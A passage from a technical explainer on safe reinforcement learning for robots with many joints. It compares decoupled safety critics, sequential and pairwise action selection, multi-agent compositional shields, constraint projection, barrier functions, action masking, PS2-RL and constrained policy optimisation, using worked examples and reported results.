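Six of the nine pairs are safe. Suppose the shield keeps a separate list of allowed settings for each motor. If it allows every setting that is safe in at least one pair, both lists contain all three settings, because full power is safe when the other motor is off. The shield then permits all nine pairs, including the three unsafe ones. The shield is safe only if every combination of settings from the two lists is safe. The largest such "product set" allows 0 and 0.5 for each motor, so it contains only four pairs and neither motor can run at full power.

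The loss grows with the number of motors. With twelve motors and a total limit of 6, 302,615 of the 531,441 combinations are safe. The largest safe product set still allows 0 and 0.5 for each motor, so it contains 4,096 combinations, or 1.4 percent of the safe ones.

A learned average has a different problem, because its values depend on how often the agent has tried each pair. For each of two datasets, the table shows the decoupled critic that fits the true danger with the least squared error. In the first, all nine pairs appear equally often. In the second, each motor is independently off 98 percent of the time and at each of its other two settings 1 percent of the time.

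| Settings | True danger | Fit to equal data | Fit when motors are mostly off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both off | 0 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| One off, one at half power | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both at half power | 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| One off, one at full power | 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| One at half power, one at full power | 1 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Both at full power | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With equal data and a threshold of 0.05, the shield permits only three of the six safe pairs. A threshold of 0.5 would separate safe from unsafe pairs, but it would no longer represent an acceptable probability of failure. When the motors are mostly off in the data, all nine pairs pass the 0.05 threshold, including the three that are certain to overload the supply. Full power looks safe because the other motor was nearly always off when the agent tried it. More data of the same kind would not help. A critic with action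 branching would have the same problem, since each branch would learn that full power fails 2 percent of the time.

For some tasks, no threshold on a sum of separate terms can separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Suppose two robot arms carry a tray, and each arm can move up or down. The tray stays level if both arms move the same way and tips if they move in opposite directions. If the estimated danger is a sum of one term per arm, the two safe pairs of moves have the same total danger as the two unsafe pairs. So if both safe pairs have a danger of 0, at least one unsafe pair must have a danger of 0 or less.

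Seyde and colleagues saw the same difficulty with rewards. In a game that rewarded two actuators for matching and penalised them for moving in opposite directions, DecQN could not reliably find a good pair of actions when the penalty was high. It succeeded when the actions accelerated a moving point over 1,000 steps, because it could use the point's observed velocity to keep both actuators pushing in the same direction. Observing the whole state might similarly help the tray-carrying arms once they are moving, but not when they start from rest.

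DecQN can earn high rewards even with inaccurate Q-values for bad actions. In another game, its values around the best actions were accurate when half of its training actions were random, but inaccurate when all of its training actions were random. *An Advantage-based Optimization Method for Reinforcement Learning in Large Action Space* (2024) notes that combining the best setting in each dimension does not guarantee the best joint action, although the result is often good enough for earning reward. A shield also needs accurate values for dangerous actions, which a well-trained agent rarely takes.

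### Choosing settings in sequence

One fix is to set the joints one after another and let each choice depend on the earlier ones. If the agent sets the first motor to full power, it can only set the second to 0, but if it sets the first to 0, it can use any setting for the second. This keeps all six safe pairs available and excludes the unsafe ones. With 12 joints and 9 bins per joint, the agent still evaluates only 108 values per decision, but it must do so in 12 successive rounds.

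When an agent chooses the joints' settings one at a time, the first joint's safety critic must predict the lowest danger still achievable with the remaining joints. If this estimate is too low, the earlier choices may leave the last joint with no safe setting. The last joint's critic evaluates the complete action, so the shield can at least detect the problem and switch to a backup policy. Luke Metz and colleagues developed a sequential method for rewards in 2017. Tavakoli and colleagues object that such a method requires choosing an order for the dimensions, and that errors in the Q-values build up along the sequence.

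A coarse-to-fine network chooses for all joints at the same time within a level, so it can coordinate them only between levels. If it chooses the upper half of the range for both motors at the first level, every finer choice overloads the power supply. Nooranbakht and colleagues note that later levels cannot correct an early mistake. Seo and colleagues suggest that their method could be combined with sequential selection, which would let the choice for the second motor depend on the choice for the first.

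### Adding terms for pairs of joints

Another repair is to add a term for each pair of joints:

Q(s, a) = Σ_i Q_i(s, a_i) + Σ_i<j Q_ij(s, a_i, a_j)

With 12 joints and 9 bins per joint, there are 66 pairs of joints with 81 combinations each. Adding the 108 single-joint values gives 5,454 outputs. The formula can represent the two motors and the tray exactly, but not twelve motors on one power supply, because whether the supply fails depends on all twelve settings at once. Hypergraph Q-networks, which Arash Tavakoli and colleagues introduced in 2021, can include terms for larger groups. Seyde and colleagues describe DecQN as a simplified version without those terms.

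The extra terms make the search harder because the agent can no longer choose each joint's setting separately. If each joint interacts only with its neighbours in a chain, the agent can still find the least dangerous action quickly by working along the chain. If every joint interacts with every other, known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of joints.

### Shields that rely on one another

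Groups of agents, such as cars, have the same problem as the two motors, because each agent chooses its own action but safety depends on the combination. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compute a separate shield for each agent. A shield that allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agents do is often too strict or does not exist. In the power-supply example, each motor would have to stay off.

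Brorholt and colleagues solve this with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one agent's shield relies on behaviour that another agent's shield guarantees. If the first motor's shield keeps it at or below 0.5, the second motor can safely use 0 and 0.5. If the shield keeps the first motor off, the second can use all three settings. These guarantees are fixed in advance, so the agents need not communicate while acting. Brorholt and colleagues order the agents and let each one rely only on guarantees from those before it, because circular reasoning can make an unsafe system appear safe.

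One test used a line of ten simulated cars, nine of them controlled by agents. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. No car's shield can guarantee this distance by itself, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a collision it can no longer control its distance to the car ahead. Shields that guarantee the distance do exist if each car can assume that the car behind will not hit it.

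Computing the shield for one agent took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use it. Computing a single shield for three cars was less than 3 percent complete after 12 hours. With the maximum distance reduced to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. The separate shields are fast to compute because each covers only three state variables, so this method also limits the growth of the state grid.

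The shielded cars had no collisions in the tests. Their policies were trained to keep the gaps small, and the best one had a total cost of 26,435, compared with about 72,000 for random actions under the same shields. The best policy trained without a shield reduced the total cost to 16,854, but only by keeping the cars so close together that they risked a crash. In a second task, a chemical plant with ten production units and over a billion joint actions, computing the shields took less than a second.

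The designer has to supply the guarantees, and Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art". The method also requires a finite-state model of the system. It suits cars because each one interacts mainly with its neighbours. In a humanoid, every joint can affect the robot's balance, so a shield that considers only a few state variables may guarantee little. But unlike separate cars, a robot's joints are usually controlled by one computer, which can check the complete action before the robot moves.

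*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) automates the search for suitable guarantees. A contract contains one promise per agent, and a program checks all the promises together, so the agents can rely on one another in a circle without making the proof invalid. In each state, the program looks for a product set of actions that keeps every promise, and it rejects the contract if it cannot keep finding one from the starting state onwards. During training, a separate algorithm tries the approved contracts and favours those that earn the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so the guarantee always holds.

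In one of the six tasks, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A shield that assumes nothing about the other two agents must keep the runner away from the doors, since either could close behind it. A contract that commits the other agents to staying on their plates lets the runner go through. For three of the tasks, including this one, no ordinary separate shields exist that can enforce the safety rules. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with separate shields and came close to a central controller that chose all the actions together.

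The search can be large. In the biggest tasks, the program considered up to 12,001 contracts and approved at most 390. The agents also lose any safe behaviour that no approved contract allows. As with the two motors, a product set cannot include all six safe pairs at once, but a contract can permit different product sets in different states.

One version of the method, Contract-IQL, gives each agent its own Q-function and lets it choose only from its approved actions. This is close to a decoupled Q-network with a proven safety constraint, but the agents learn separately instead of sharing an average. Adalat and colleagues also tested a learner that adds up the agents' Q-values, as DecQN does, but only as a baseline without contracts. The decoupled networks of Seyde, Seo, Nooranbakht and their colleagues have no such safety constraint, and their experiments measured reward or task success,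 not safety violations.

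## Describing safe actions by constraints instead of a list

If the two motors on one power supply can run at any power between 0 and 1, they have infinitely many safe pairs of settings, so no program can list them all. The inequality u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 describes every safe pair, where u is the control engineer's symbol for an action. Twelve motors with a shared limit also need only one inequality. This works whenever someone knows the physics well enough to write the inequality, or can learn it from data.

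### Projecting onto one constraint

Suppose the safe actions are those with g·u ≤ h, where g is a list of weights, h is a limit, and g·u means g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … If the agent's proposal u breaks the limit, the shield looks for the nearest action v that meets it:

minimise ‖v − u‖² subject to g·v ≤ h

The nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit, because any action inside it could move closer to u. The shortest way from u to the limit runs straight along g, since sideways movement adds distance without lowering g·v. So v = u − λg for some number λ. Substituting this into g·v = h gives

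λ = (g·u − h) / (g·g)

If u = (0.9, 0.8), g = (1, 1) and h = 1, the proposal exceeds the limit by 0.7. Since g·g = 2, λ = 0.35 and v = (0.55, 0.45). The calculation takes a few multiplications per motor, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of motors.

With several inequalities, the formula can fail. Suppose three motors share a total limit of 1 and the agent proposes (1, 1, 0). The formula gives (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), but no motor can run below 0. Raising the negative setting to 0 brings the total to 1.33, which overloads the supply. Solving for all the inequalities together gives the correct answer, (0.5, 0.5, 0). This is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

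Any set described by such inequalities is convex, meaning that a mixture of two safe actions is also safe. The set of actions that a neural safety critic rates below ε may not be convex. For example, steering left or right around an obstacle can be safe even though a mixture of the two would hit it. The search for the nearest safe action can therefore get stuck in a local minimum. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) first tried a network that took both state and action as input. This corrected unsafe actions, but every decision needed its own run of gradient descent, with carefully chosen step sizes and no guarantee of finding the nearest safe action.

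### From safe states to safe actions

Safety limits usually concern states, such as the distance to a wall, so they have to be converted into limits on actions. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, a function B(s) that is at least 0 in every permitted state. The controller must choose actions that keep B from falling faster than αB(s), where α is a positive constant. The allowed rate of decrease shrinks as B does, reaching 0 when B is 0.

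This condition is linear in the action if the system is control-affine, meaning that it moves according to

ds/dt = f(s) + F(s)u

Here f(s) is how the state changes by itself and F(s)u is the effect of the action. As Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the barrier condition then becomes

∇B(s) · (f(s) + F(s)u) ≥ −αB(s)

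For any state, everything except u is a known number, so this constraint has the form g·u ≤ h. The program recalculates g and h at every decision.

In the earlier example, the car is d = 50 metres from a wall and moving at v = 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The distance that would remain after a full stop is B = d − v²/10, which is 50 − 40 = 10. If the car accelerates at u, B changes at a rate of −v − vu/5, or −20 − 4u. With α = 1 per second, the condition is −20 − 4u ≥ −10, so u ≤ −2.5, which means the car must brake at half strength or more. Once B reaches 0, the same condition requires full braking.

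Finding B is the difficult part. If the designer had used the distance d alone, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain u, so the condition would not constrain how hard the car brakes. Guerrier and colleagues note that designing a barrier function often requires considerable knowledge of the system. Krasowski and colleagues write that the time to compute one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that moving obstacles make the task harder.

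### A learned safety layer

Dalal and colleagues learned the inequality from data. Their systems have safety signals, such as a temperature c that must stay below a limit C. For each signal, a small neural network takes the state and outputs the weights g(s), which predict the signal after the next step:

next value ≈ c(s) + g(s)·u

The safe actions are then those with g(s)·u ≤ C − c(s). The network's prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is always linear in the action, so the projection formula applies.

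They trained the networks on 1,000 episodes of random actions and added the projection as a final layer to the policy of a DDPG agent. In four simulated tasks, the agent moved a ball or a spaceship towards a target without touching the walls. With the safety layer, the agent violated no constraints in any of the ten training runs per task. When they instead penalised the agent for approaching the walls, it violated the constraints many times at all six margins they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

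These results are not backed by a proof, because the linear model is only an approximation. The model also predicts only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is enough when actions have short-term consequences, and to allow for inertia, they started correcting the ball 0.1 from the edge of a region of width 1. A car at 20 metres per second would need a margin of 40 metres. Their formula also assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time, which is not true for the three motors.

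When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed throughout each training episode, the predictions were more accurate than with constantly changing actions, but the safety layer worked less well. A low error on test data therefore does not show that the layer is safe.

### Coarse proposals with continuous corrections

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) pairs Q-learning on a short list of actions with a correction over the full continuous range. The agent picks the listed action with the highest Q-value. The governor then makes the smallest change that keeps the next state in a safe set under any disturbance within known limits. A coarse list may reduce the agent's reward, but does not affect its safety. The same correction could also apply to actions proposed by a decoupled Q-network. If the network proposed full power for both motors,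 the correction would reduce this to half power for each.

A program computes the safe set in advance by working backwards from the unsafe states, much as grid methods do when they delete cells. It stores the growing unsafe region as polytopes (shapes with flat sides), so it needs no grid. The method requires a linear model of the system.

The governor can also handle obstacles, which make the safe set non-convex. To stay out of a rectangle, a robot must be to its left, to its right, above it or below it. Mixed-integer optimisation chooses among these options, using a yes-or-no variable for each side. This keeps the routes on both sides of an obstacle available, but solving can be slow when there are many obstacles.

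Li and colleagues tested the governor on cruise control, which has three state variables and one action. The car had to stay between 1 and 2 seconds behind a vehicle that could speed up or slow down at 1.5 metres per second squared. There were no violations during 20 training runs, and each correction took about 30 milliseconds. The guarantee assumes that the backward computation continues until the safe set stops changing, but the experiment stopped it after ten half-second steps. If the set was still shrinking, the governor ensured a safe course only for the next five seconds.

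### What projection hides from the agent

Projection can map many proposed actions to the same safe action. For example, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.75, 0.65) both become (0.55, 0.45) and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that the second proposal was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

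An agent trained with projection can treat the projection as part of the environment and learn its effects by experience, or treat it as the last layer of its own policy and calculate how changes to the proposed action affect the executed one. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same. Aliasing does more harm in the second case, because the agent calculates that a small step towards safety would not change the executed action, and so gets no signal to take it. Adding a penalty for the distance between proposed and executed actions restores that signal. With suitable corrections of this kind, the second approach matched or beat the first in a range of tasks.

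Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid abrupt corrections by blending the agent's proposal with the action of a safe controller:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger increases, which also reduces random exploration near danger. At λ = 0.5, for example, the variance of the agent's actions falls to a quarter. Cao and colleagues report that their method is about as safe as standard filters in simulation, and they trained a real cart to balance a pole. Their formula for λ assumes that the safety margin changes linearly between the two actions, so it is only approximate in most systems.

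### Masking with a continuous set

Masking can avoid aliasing by mapping each proposed action to a different safe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* did this by rescaling the full range of actions to a smaller box. A box fits the set of safe actions badly when safety depends on a combination of settings, so *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to other convex shapes with three kinds of mask.

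The ray mask draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks it until it fits inside the set. For the two motors, the safe set is a triangle with its centre at (0.33, 0.33). The proposal (0.9, 0.8) becomes (0.49, 0.46). A safe proposal such as (0.5, 0.4) also moves, to (0.39, 0.36), but no two proposals end up at the same point.

The generator mask uses a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a fixed number of arrows. Each point in the shape is the centre plus some multiple, between −1 and 1, of each arrow. The policy outputs these multiples, so its action always lies inside the shape. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so one inside the motors' triangle can cover at most two-thirds of it. The distributional mask keeps the policy's probabilities inside the safe set, sets them to zero outside it, and samples an action by taking a long random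 walk inside the set.

Stolz and colleagues trained agents with PPO on four tasks, and the table includes three of them. In Seeker, a point moves around an obstacle to reach a goal. In the quadrotor task, a drone with four rotors has to hover. Walker2D is a two-legged robot with six action dimensions. Returns are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Seeker: return | Seeker: hours | Quadrotor: return | Quadrotor: hours | Walker2D: return | Walker2D: hours |
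| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | −71.0 | 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Random safe replacement | −60.2 | 0.82 | −0.68 | 1.8 | 235 | 0.88 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | 0.87 | −0.63 | 2.0 | 1,942 | 0.96 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | 0.70 | −0.68 | 1.5 | 1,444 | 0.56 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | 1.62 | −0.66 | 3.1 | not tested | about 60 |

On Walker2D, training took about 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a mask, 2.7 times as long with the ray mask and an estimated 170 times as long with the distributional mask. The random walk needs n³ steps for n action dimensions, or 216 steps for six dimensions.

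The masks require someone to supply a convex safe set with a known centre and boundary, so they do not cover safe sets made of separate pieces. In Seeker, a program computed a new set at every step, and training took at least 15 times as long as without a mask. In the quadrotor task, a program also had to compute a control-invariant set beforehand. Walker2D was easier because its set never changed. The set limited the combined power of the motors and did nothing to stop the robot from falling. The masked agents had a large advantage there because episodes ended whenever an action exceeded the power limit. Without that rule, ordinary PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05 percent of its actions were within the limit.

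### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types of shield on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two actions. All the shields used the same precomputed safe set, so they differed only in how they enforced it. The researchers trained five versions of standard learning algorithms ten times each.

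None of the shielded agents left the safe set, whereas unshielded agents still violated the limits after their performance levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and required fewer interventions. A small penalty for each intervention improved replacement and projection enough that both outperformed the unshielded average.

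A random safe action could work better than the nearest one because projection always picks an action on the boundary of the safe set, which Krasowski and colleagues found often leads to a state with few safe actions left. Small rounding errors could then leave the solver with no solution, so projection needed a backup. They advise against projection unless a barrier function or a similar formulation already exists. But Stolz and colleagues found that masking with better-fitting shapes clearly beat random replacement in Seeker and Walker2D, so the ranking depends on the task and the shape of the set. Both studies left open how to obtain the safe set for a large system. Krasowski and colleagues' method converts the set into a list of inequalities, which they say takes too much computation in high dimensions.

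### PS2-RL: a safe set computed from a backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL. The method checks only whether a backup policy could bring the system to safety from its current state, so it doesn't have to compute the whole safe set.

The designer provides a base set, which is a small region around a stable condition such as steady flight, and a simple controller that provably keeps the system there. Outside the base set, a neural network steers the system towards it. Together, the network and the controller form the backup policy. At every decision, a program simulates this policy for a fixed time. If this simulation, called a backup rollout, stays safe and ends in the base set, the current state is recoverable.

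The recoverable states form a control-invariant set, because following the backup policy always leads to another recoverable state. Using this set doesn't require storing it or proving anything about the neural network. If the network performs poorly, its rollouts fail and the set shrinks, but every state in it is still safe. By contrast, errors in a learned safety critic can make dangerous states look safe.

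The program must also determine which actions keep the system recoverable. It calculates how a small change in the current state would alter the safety margin at each point of the rollout. As with a barrier function, no margin may shrink faster than a set rate, which gives one linear inequality per point. For the car, the backup policy is to brake fully and the base set is standing still. The rollout ends 10 metres from the wall, and the resulting inequality is again u ≤ −2.5, this time obtained by simulation instead of the formula for stopping distance.

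A projection layer then finds the nearest action that satisfies all the inequalities. The backup policy's action always satisfies them, so a solution exists. The allowed set is still convex, so if driving straight ahead is unsafe, the set can contain swerves to the left or to the right, but not both.

### Training and guarantees

Training has two phases. In the first, the backup policy learns from a Q-function that equals β^N if the system safely reaches the base set in N steps, and 0 if it fails, where β is slightly below 1. Training therefore rewards reaching the base set safely and quickly. In the second phase, the backup policy stays fixed and a task policy learns with the projection layer attached.

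Yun and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state, even if the task policy is untrained. They also prove that the layer can approximate any policy that meets the inequalities, as closely as the underlying network allows. The best such policy may still get less reward than the best safe policy overall, because the backup policy may be unable to recover from some states that a better one could.

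The computation grows much more slowly with the number of state variables than it does for a grid. The part of the rollout that needs the most computation grows with the cube of that number, so doubling the number of variables multiplies that part's computation by eight.

### Tests of PS2-RL

Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on a vehicle with three state variables and a quadrotor with ten. In both tasks, they deliberately gave the agent a path that left the safe area. The vehicle's path swung 2.5 metres to each side in a lane that allowed 1.8. The quadrotor's path was a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling. The table shows the typical distance from the path and the share of 10,000 test episodes without a violation.

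| Method | Vehicle: error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC, automatically adjusted penalty | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Barrier function filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
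| Switching to a backup policy | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

Of the methods with no violations, PS2-RL with a learned backup policy had the smallest error. The barrier function filter was also safe on the quadrotor, but its inequality could only adjust thrust, because tilting the aircraft affects its height less directly. Learning the backup policy helped most near the ceiling, where the learned policy could recover from 69 percent of the relevant states, compared with 36 percent for the hand-designed one. On the vehicle, where a grid solution is possible, a version with a longer rollout covered 98 percent of the largest safe set on the slice examined.

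When Yun and colleagues removed the projection layer after training, no episode was safe. When they trained the task policy without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the errors were 41 to 45 percent larger. On the quadrotor, adding two walls increased the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time per decision from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. They also had to redesign the base set and retrain the policies for the walls.

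The guarantee requires a known, deterministic, control-affine model of the system, or an equivalent simulator from which a program can calculate sensitivities. Gusts of wind or an error in the drone's assumed mass would break this condition. The agent must also know its full state. The program checks only a limited number of points along each rollout, so the proof also assumes smooth motion and a fast enough controller to cover the moments in between. Yun and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot, and they leave uncertain dynamics and camera-based constraints to future work. Ten state variables is well beyond what grids can usually handle, but the humanoid in the fall-prediction experiments had 37 degrees of freedom.

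### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation trains a policy to maximise reward while keeping expected total cost within a limit. It does not need a safe action set, a barrier function or a model of the system. The policy network outputs a continuous action directly, so adding a joint adds an output and does not multiply the number of actions to check.

CPO, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, also uses a linear inequality, but applies it to the network's parameters θ. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each update solves approximately

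maximise w·Δθ subject to C + b·Δθ ≤ d and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, w and b estimate how that change affects return and cost, respectively, C is the current expected cost and d is the budget. The last condition, with its matrix H and limit δ, keeps the new policy close to the old one. If the current cost is 12 and the budget is 10, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 2. The prediction relies on sampled data and a linear approximation, so CPO checks each update before accepting it.

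Lagrangian methods are simpler. They subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, raising the penalty while cost is over budget and lowering it while cost is under budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy may violate the constraint while the penalty is still adjusting, and that these methods are no substitute for a shield. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) notes that CPO and Lagrangian methods focus on expected cost and typically do not keep every run safe during training.

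Yun and colleagues' comparison makes constrained policy optimisation (CPO) look worse than it probably is. Its error of 10.6 metres on a loop with a 1.5-metre radius suggests that it failed to learn the quadrotor task at all. Both tasks also rewarded the agent for approaching the edge of the safe area, where a constraint on average cost gives the least assurance of safety.

Newer methods have done better on standard navigation tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) introduces CCPO and compares it with CPO and six other methods over five training runs. CCPO had the lowest average violation rate on three of four tasks. In CarGoal, its violation rate was 0.48 percent, compared with 6.56 percent for FRI, and its return was only 7 percent lower (28.6 compared with 30.7). In RacecarGoal, it again had fewer violations than FRI, but the gap in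 return was larger. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a method that kept expected cost within budget in all its navigation and speed-limit tasks and earned at least as much reward as the alternatives, with the largest gains in navigation.

These results do not show that the new methods are as safe as PS2-RL, because the tasks differ and a violation rate of 0.48 percent is above zero. But PS2-RL needs equations of motion that nobody has for many tasks, such as handling soft objects using camera images. Constrained policy optimisation can still train a policy for these tasks, as long as the cost of each step can be measured.
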